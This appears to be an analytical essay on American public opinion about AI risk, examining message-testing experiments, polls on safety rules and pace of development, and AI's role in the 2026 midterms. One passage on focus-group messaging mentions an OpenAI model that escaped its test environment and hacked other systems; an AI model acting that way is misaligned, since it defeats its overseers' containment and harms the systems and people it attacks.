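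But the experiments tested only whether readers get distracted, and readers can worry about deepfakes and extinction at once. A parliamentary committee has to choose between them because its time is limited. Critics who fear that lawmakers, journalists and research funders will neglect present harms are concerned with choices that surveys of the public cannot measure.

The participants also gave catastrophic outcomes and present harms about the same score for how large their impact would be if they occurred. Taken literally, these scores mean that human extinction would be about as significant as biased software. People may have scored both high because the scale stops at ten, or they may not have pictured extinction at all.

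Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk less about extinction because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no experience of such an event. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans, recruited with quotas, to compare 18 messages on six themes. Each person chose the most and the least compelling of four messages, 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked as most compelling, messages about children second and messages about extinction last.

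The study had no control group and measured which messages people preferred to others, so one message would rank first and another last even if none of the 18 changed anyone's mind. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction did change beliefs, so a message can rank last and still have an effect. People may also be poor judges of what would persuade them. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, one of several organisations behind the study that want the public to press for action on AI, so they have reason to look for messages that mobilise people. That makes their conclusion about extinction more surprising, but it does not make up for the lack of a control group.

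In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious asked conservative and liberal focus groups to react to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most effective story began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Telling the story this way would avoid a choice between present and future dangers. But people in focus groups volunteer, hear one another's opinions and know that messages are being tested on them, so their approval is weak evidence that the story would persuade other people.

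### Who delivers the message

Research on trust suggests that a warning should have more effect when it comes from a source people trust. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told 2,142 Americans either that AI saves energy or that it uses enormous amounts of it, and attributed each message to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing.

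On a scale from −100 to +100, the control group rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5. The positive text raised the score by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The source made hardly any difference to support for regulation or to most other answers.

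Readers of the negative text, which was only about energy, also expected AI to be worse for humanity in general, by 10.5 points. An opinion about one harm therefore seems to affect opinions about others, as in Hoes and Gilardi's February experiment. This might help explain why concerns about very different dangers of AI rise and fall together in polls.

Messengers may still matter despite this result. The journalist was reporting on scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. The experiment did not compare a trusted source with a distrusted one, such as the head of an AI company warning about the company's own product. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment with 635 Chinese adults that did include AI companies, along with governments, scientists, traditional media, science influencers and AI itself.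 But it had only about 53 people for each of its 12 combinations of source and type of risk, so it could detect only large differences.

Another approach is to tell people what experts agree on. In the gateway belief model, which researchers developed for other scientific topics, people first change their view of what experts think, then their own beliefs, and finally what they support. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments on messages about beneficial uses of AI. The messages led people to see more agreement among experts. People who saw more agreement had more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these were associated with greater support for AI research.

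The message affected support indirectly. The experiments randomized who read it but not who became hopeful, so the evidence for the later steps is correlational. The experiments also tested good news, and an honest message of this kind about extinction would be difficult to write because AI researchers' estimates differ so widely. It could say that many researchers see some risk, but not that they agree on how large it is.

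Politicians differ from other messengers because their supporters may adopt their opinions out of loyalty. Battiston and colleagues came close to testing this in autumn 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, recruited to match each country's population by age, sex and region. Participants read either a fictional politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation or no statement. The optimistic politician promised to promote the technology, the pessimistic one promised to protect workers from it, and the balanced one promised both. The table shows how far each statement moved people's answers, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

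| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

In the control group, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share, but it did not make people think they were more likely to lose their own jobs. People can therefore want government action on AI without fearing for themselves, so seeing job loss as somebody else's problem can't fully explain Menon and Zhang's results. The statements had less effect on support for specific policies, though all three, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution.

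The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, while the pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. This brought people's views closer together, whereas information about nanotechnology drove Kahan's cultural groups apart. Battiston and colleagues found that the effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. But they collected their answers before Republicans and Democrats diverged over AI, and the politician in their experiment was fictional. The experiment therefore can't show how Republicans would react to Trump calling the danger a hoax, or how Democrats would react to a warning from one of their own leaders.

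### Half an hour with ChatGPT

To test whether using AI reassures people, which polls can't show, Haslberger and colleagues ran an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults recruited through YouGov. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complex document. The researchers split the participants at random, encouraging 504 to use ChatGPT and telling the other 537 not to. The survey typically took 28 minutes, and the best performers in each group earned a bonus.

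In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, participants who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely than the others to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people fear for their jobs and like AI less, but on average these participants were no more worried about their own jobs than the others.

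That average combines differences in opposite directions. Among people without a university degree, 14% of the ChatGPT group and 6% of the control group thought they might lose their job to somebody with better technological skills. Among graduates, the shares were 8% and 11%. These groups are small and the researchers looked at several of them, so the result needs to be replicated. Still, a person could plausibly be impressed by a tool and also worry that colleagues will use it better.

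People who used ChatGPT were also more supportive of government training for everyone who wants it, and placed themselves further left politically. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expect to gain from AI become more concerned about those who will lose. They did not register this explanation in advance, so it needs a new test. People may also have placed themselves further left partly to be consistent, because they had just answered questions about what the state should provide.

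This is the best evidence that using AI can make people less afraid of it, but everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, though 23% said they never used it. People who had refused to sign up might have reacted differently. The tasks were also ones ChatGPT is likely to help with, and participants had no reason to discover its failures. A similar experiment with an AI agent that deleted someone's files might produce the opposite result. A more favourable opinion also doesn't show that people have learned anything about extinction, because they can't tell from writing a better email whether future systems will escape human control.

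### A book event at Harvard

Far larger changes appeared at a public event, not an experiment, at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns about superintelligence, spoke for 13 minutes about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

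*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed the same anonymous survey before and after. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

This 20-point rise makes the change look larger than it was. Participants chose one of seven ranges, and the reported figures are the midpoints of the ranges containing the median, which moved from 40–60% to 60–80%. When the median is close to the boundary between two ranges, a few changed answers can move it by a whole range. The average, which takes every answer into account, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

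| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Higher estimate | Lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before. Newcomers changed most, as one would expect, since more of what they heard was new to them. But there were only 15 newcomers, and only two people in the expert group changed their answers. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity after the event, so some people may have rated theirs lower because an hour of argument had shown them how little they had known.

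The audience chose to attend and was unusually interested in the subject, so the results can't show how the general public would respond. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 YouGov poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Such an audience may be easier to persuade than others or may have less room to change, and it isn't possible to tell which from this event alone.

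The comparison also leaves out half of the audience, the 40 people who answered only the first survey. Some of them may have left because they disagreed. If 24 of the 40 had lowered their estimates and the other 16 had not changed theirs, more people in the audience would have lowered their estimates than raised them.

Without a control group, Kestin and Soares also can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the rest of the evening. An hour of thinking about extinction might raise people's estimates regardless of who spoke. Even in an anonymous survey, people may have wanted to agree with a speaker they had just heard, and Soares is one of the two researchers. A fairer test would have signed up twice as many people as the room could hold, chosen the audience at random and surveyed everyone, including those not chosen. The results would still apply only to people who wanted to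 come, but they would show whether the event changed their minds.

Asking people how their own views changed gives even weaker evidence. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes a pilot study of 100 people who spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. People who have just read a warning can guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and without an earlier measurement or a control group, their answers can't be checked.

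### Weeks later, and away from the survey

Most of these studies record what people say within minutes of reading, watching or listening. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. By then, the groups that had read different statements no longer differed detectably in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or which policies they preferred.

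The effect may not have vanished. With about 750 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to five points. The pessimistic statement had originally raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, so half of that effect could have remained undetected. Only about a quarter of the original participants answered again, and between the two surveys Donald Trump won the American election and the German government collapsed. Still, a single message from a fictional politician probably had little lasting influence, though people who hear the same message every week may react differently.

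Few of these experiments measure what people do. A trial registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which ran in June 2026, measured whether participants opted in to improving their skills. Battiston and colleagues offered real petitions on Change.org, one for each of the three positions. About 43% of participants said they would sign one, but only around 3% of all participants did so through the link at the end of the survey. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any politician's words persuaded anyone to sign.

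## What the public wants done, and how much it weighs in politics

In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people said they would sign a petition about AI than actually signed one. Polls on AI policy have a similar weakness, because people can agree with a pollster without having to act. Large majorities of Americans say they want safety rules and slower development, even when the question mentions China or slower progress, but far fewer choose a candidate because of AI.

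### Safety rules and the pace of development

General principles get the most support. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 91% of Americans thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who thought it very important. "Guardrails" can mean anything from a warning label to a ban, so a lawmaker can learn little from this result. Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported and 9% opposed requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development".

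That question describes slower development as a drawback, but most respondents would not have seen it as one. Quinnipiac gave them four options for what American AI companies should do. Of the respondents, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. Because 86% of respondents supported the standards and only 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, at least about two in five of the remaining 23% must have supported the standards too.

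Other pollsters have asked whether AI is advancing too quickly. The table shows percentages from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a poll by YouGov and *The Economist*, and the poll by the Associated Press and NORC that *Fortune* published.

| Poll | When | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63 | 19 | 2 |
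| YouGov | 29 May to 1 June 2026 | 65 | 22 | 1 |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | Published October 2026 | 64 | 27 | 8 |

The share who say "too fast" is unusually stable for a question about AI. It hardly changed over seven months that included the alarming news of September, and it was similar whether many people were unsure (16% in Pew's poll) or few were (about 1% in AP-NORC's). In a Fox News poll, six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). The lowest figure is half of voters, in a September poll reported in Gold (2026), *The public wants a say in AI development*.

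The total has stayed stable, but the difference between the parties may be growing. In YouGov's poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans did. The polls used different samples and wording, but by the autumn the parties also differed more on other questions about AI.

### A ban is popular until there is another option

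In the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% of American adults supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. That figure is a poor guide to how many people would choose a ban over a milder policy, as the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows. The institute, which researches AI policy, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. It drew them from online panels that people volunteer to join and weighted their answers to match the population on traits such as age, education and 2024 vote.

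Respondents preferred a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe, to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. About two thirds of the ban's support in the first comparison therefore seems to have come from people who mainly wanted some regulation and chose the ban because the only alternative was none.

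Shortly before the midterm elections, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Voters can oppose this without supporting a law against it, so the figure is hard to compare with the others.

| Poll | What respondents supported | Alternative offered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
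| AIMS, 2023 | A ban on smarter-than-human AI | None | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stopping until safety can be evaluated | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% |

So between a fifth and a third of Americans seem to prefer stopping to every milder option pollsters have offered. A much larger group would accept a stop if they thought the alternative was doing nothing.

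Restrictions are more popular when they come with conditions. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Disagreeing would mean accepting AI that nobody can control or turn off, which hardly anyone wants. The off-switch question also left out how the switch would work, who would hold it and what it would cost. An off switch could mean cutting the power to a data centre or withdrawing customers' access to a model, and a voter might support one and oppose the other.

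### China, costs and sponsors

Opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would make the United States fall behind China. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages potential risks and rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred the careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid advances, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). In an Axios Harris poll earlier that year, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% wanted rapid advances, according to *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast, 2025).

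The two results are almost the same, so mentioning China does not seem to have reduced support for caution. But both polls used wording that made caution sound attractive, and few people would say they were against being careful or getting something right. The AP-NORC poll gives better evidence because people rated each goal separately. About eight in ten Americans gave high importance to keeping AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with China.

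None of these questions asked people to give up anything of their own, but a conjoint experiment, a type of survey experiment, can. Researchers show each person two packages of policies and ask which they prefer. Each package randomly combines features such as whether the government tests new AI models, how long new medicines are delayed, whether electricity bills rise and whether China takes the lead in AI. From thousands of choices, researchers can calculate how much each feature raises or lowers support for a package. If people supported testing only in packages that didn't delay medicines, a lawmaker would know that support for testing was weak.

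The AI Policy Institute tried to test how firm support for federal oversight was by attaching counter-arguments to its options. Across eight questions, support ranged from 59% for having the government check the strongest models for national-security risks to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. A formal review before release got 65% when people simply supported or opposed it, and 68% when they chose between it and a light-touch approach. The counter-arguments therefore did little to reduce support. Support was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, only half of whom preferred required reviews to voluntary ones, compared with 65% of all voters.

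The institute wrote the questions and chose what to emphasise. Its description of mandatory standards mentioned preventing AI from being used to make bioweapons and from escaping human control, which gave people a strong reason to choose that option. Three of its conclusions also go further than its data.

It reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre if it comes with guardrails. But when the alternative was to have no data centre, 47% of all voters chose one with guardrails and 38% chose none. The higher figures must come from a question where the only alternative was a data centre without AI rules, so people who wanted no data centre could not say so.

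Among Republicans, 61% supported government-led safety standards and 49% supported coordination with allies. A chart leaves out both measures, though according to its title every oversight measure the institute tested "clears 65%" among Republicans.

The institute also calls overriding state AI laws its least popular proposal, because only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI. Another 20% would always let states set their own rules, and 50% would let states act until Congress passes a law. The institute combines the last two groups to report that 70% want states to keep some authority. Opponents of state laws could instead combine the 50% and the 16% to argue that two thirds would accept an end to state regulation once a federal law exists. The main pro-industry campaign group also wants one federal law to replace state laws, although it would probably prefer a weaker law than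 these voters have in mind.

### Fear, trust and support for rules

Many people who are not especially worried about AI still want it restricted. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 56% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, but 86% wanted an off switch. Even if every concerned voter wanted one, at least two thirds of the others must have wanted one too. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent standards, so at least about half of the rest supported them. People can want rules for AI, as they do for lifts, without thinking that it is likely to kill them.

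Comparisons between groups give mixed evidence on whether people who are more concerned about AI are more likely to support safety measures. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 41% were more concerned than excited and 74% wanted an off switch, both below the figures for all voters. But Republicans were less concerned than Democrats (52% against 61%) and slightly more likely to support a formal review before release (66% against 64%). In both parties, 72% supported mandatory safety testing.

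These comparisons can't isolate the effect of fear, because young and old voters also differ in party, trust in institutions and much else. Experiments avoid this problem, and they suggest that alarming information can increase support a little, as the gloomy news article described earlier did for federal regulation. But forecasts that advanced AI would arrive sooner did not change views on policy in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

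Support for regulation doesn't seem to require trust in the government either. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and that share has changed little since 2023. Yet the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Many people apparently expect the government to regulate AI badly but still prefer it to the companies, whose leaders they trust very little. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 57% were confident that the government could regulate AI, although Trump opposes strict regulation. They may have been expressing confidence in the people running the government, so their answers are weak evidence of how much regulation they want.

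### Help for workers

Experts and the public agree on some responses to job losses and disagree sharply on others. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked 69 economists and 401 members of the public about the same policies between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours on average, so the members of the public, who came from an online platform for paid research, were more patient than most Americans. Only about a third of the economists were based in North America, though the researchers weighted their answers to correct for this.

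Each policy came with its cost and a way to pay for it. Retraining would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for two years, funded by a small payroll tax. Better unemployment insurance would pay them 75% of their old salary for up to 18 months. A tax on companies that use a lot of electricity for AI would fund payments to consumers. A universal basic income would give every adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 15% value-added tax, a type of sales tax. A job guarantee would offer anyone who wanted it a federal job at $15 an hour or more, funded by a 0.5% value-added tax. The table shows the percentage who would adopt each policy with at most minor changes.

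| Policy | Economists | AI industry and policy experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 72 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| Better unemployment insurance | 62 | 56 | 63 | 64 |
| Tax on AI's electricity use | 31 | 42 | 45 | 55 |
| Universal basic income | 37 | 35 | 40 | 48 |
| Job guarantee | 14 | 35 | 29 | 57 |

All four groups liked retraining best. They differed most on the job guarantee, which the public was four times as likely as economists to support. The 25-point gap between the public and economists on the electricity tax is also too large to be chance. The public favoured basic income by 48% to 30%, while economists were almost evenly split, with 37% for and 38% against. That 11-point gap in support could be chance, because with only 69 economists the margin of error for the difference is about 12 points. The public was more willing than economists to support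 large programmes, but basic income did not have a majority in any group.

Economists expected a job guarantee to raise the share of adults who have or want a job by one percentage point by 2030, more than any other policy in the survey. They expected basic income to lower that share by two points. Most still rejected the guarantee, probably because they thought the jobs would be wasteful or would draw people away from more useful work.

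The public and economists have similar expectations about AI, so those don't explain the gap either. The public put the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 at 18% on average, and economists put it at 14%. Both groups expected the economy to grow about 2.5% a year. People who agree about the future can still disagree about what the government owes someone who loses a job, so persuading the public to accept economists' forecasts would probably not change its views on policy. The survey had no questions about safety testing or limits on AI development, so it can't show whether experts and the public disagree about those.

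Economists put the chance that the United States would adopt a basic income or a job guarantee by the end of 2026 at less than 1%.

### How many people vote on AI

Whether politicians act on these opinions depends partly on how much the issue matters to voters. Polls on AI's importance in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 produced very different results. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1%, according to the firm's head, Brent Buchanan (reported in Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor (cited in Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*).

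| Source | What people were asked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poll cited by Epoch AI, end of 2025 | The country's most important problem | 0.6% named computers or technology |
| *The Argument*, early summer 2026 | Their two most important political issues | 6% included AI |
| Cygnal, in Mills, November 2026 | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI |
| NBC exit poll, in Gage, November 2026 | Whether AI and data centres were a factor | 56% said crucial or major |

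Both November figures can be right, because a voter can call prices, health care, corruption, immigration and AI all major factors and still choose prices as the one that mattered most. NBC's question also named AI, which reminded people of it, and combined it with data centres, which can affect a voter's neighbourhood directly. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says that a majority of voters told exit pollsters data centres were a top issue for them. If this refers to the same question, "top issue" is an exaggeration, since a voter may have many major factors.

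In a district with 300,000 voters, 1% would be 3,000 people. If two thirds of them chose the candidate who promised stricter AI rules, that candidate would gain 1,000 votes over the opponent, or a third of a percentage point, which would decide only an extremely close race. But the 1% leaves out people for whom AI was one of several reasons, and there may be many more of them.

Cygnal's respondents still wanted action. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said in the same discussion that voters felt the world was changing faster and that they had less and less control over it, but were not angry about any one thing AI had done. A survey question about AI would miss some of that feeling, because voters might describe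 it as worry about the economy.

### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Hashim (2026), writing the day after the vote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, treats AI as a minor cause of the result and says it does not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Other articles give AI a larger role. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped them win.

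Voters expressed their views most directly in 41 local ballot measures about data centres in ten states. According to Gage, the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that exit polls also found big majorities of voters opposed to building data centres in their community. Candidates had noticed this opposition, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line positions on data centres in the platforms of the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

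A resident may oppose a data centre because of noise, land use or electricity bills without wanting safety tests for AI models or having an opinion about superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute's poll does suggest some connection between opposing data centres and wanting AI rules. A local ban on data centres had 57% support when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules, but 38% when the data centre's AI systems would be subject to guardrails. Those guardrails included retraining for workers as well as protection against extreme risks, so the 19-point change can't be attributed to fear of AI itself.

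Interest groups that wanted their side to look strong also published polls. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in contested areas. The polling firm Hart Research found this in an exit poll that the campaign group Climate Power publicised. The figure may well be accurate, but Climate Power would have had little reason to publicise a Republican advantage.

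Campaign spending is a better test of whether a candidate's position on AI won votes. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $72.3 million on AI causes, according to Gage's guide. Of that, groups that favour faster development spent $27.9 million and groups that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Both sides got money from AI companies or their leaders. The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind the Public First network, which favours safety rules. This network is not the research company of the same name that ran Politico's poll.

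Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races that Gage counts. Two groups hostile to the industry's money claimed a perfect record because all ten candidates they targeted lost (11 by their count, which included Jon Husted twice). Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing. The swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

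The Public First network supported candidates from both parties, which makes its results more informative. Its four Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans Gage lists did. If voters had chosen mainly on AI safety, its Republicans should have done better. In one Florida district, Public First, funded by the safety movement, supported the Republican, Scott Singer. He lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by the industry-funded Leading the Future. Perhaps the Republicans would have lost by more without the support, but their party evidently mattered more to voters than who paid for their advertisements.

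### Will opinion become law?

One view is that the election gave Congress a reason to regulate AI and the votes to do it. Hashim expects Democrats to hold as many as 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to proceed, so they might have to persuade as few as four Republicans. He also thinks the defeat of industry-backed candidates will make members less afraid of the industry's money. He expects Congress to pass a law in the first few months of 2027 that sets tough safety standards and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She is a Democratic member of Congress who has already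 co-written an AI bill, so she has an interest in reading the result that way.

Congress passes many laws that few voters think about, so low salience need not prevent a law on AI. A member who votes for something that 86% of the public supports takes little risk. Agreement between the parties would help, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found Americans much less divided by party over AI than over immigration, inflation and the economy. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist there, said that either party could gain if it convinced the public that its approach was right.

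The other view is that support this broad and shallow will not be enough to pass a difficult law. A member who votes against safety testing, or delays it, also takes little risk if 1% of voters base their vote on AI. Companies that would have to pay for the rules will track every clause, while most of the 86% will never learn how their representative voted. Wide agreement on "standards" also hides disagreements that a law has to settle, such as who sets the standards, which models they cover and whether they replace state laws.

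President Trump would also have to sign any law. If he refused, overriding him would take two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. On Hashim's highest estimate, Democrats would be 11 senators and 29 representatives short. Hashim thinks the defeat could make Trump more willing to sign, but admits nothing about him is certain.

Democrats may not agree among themselves either. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to fracture because its new members have very different politics, and because voters will judge it in 2028 by whether AI policy has improved their daily lives. There may be little time to pass an AI law. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, argued before the election that the best opportunity would come right after the midterms and end when the next primary campaigns began.

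The evidence from November fits the first view better for data centres and the second view better for AI models. Of the 41 communities that voted directly on nearby data centres, 40 went against the industry. Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centres. No comparable group of voters demanded that the government test AI models before release, although far more people say they support such tests than oppose them.
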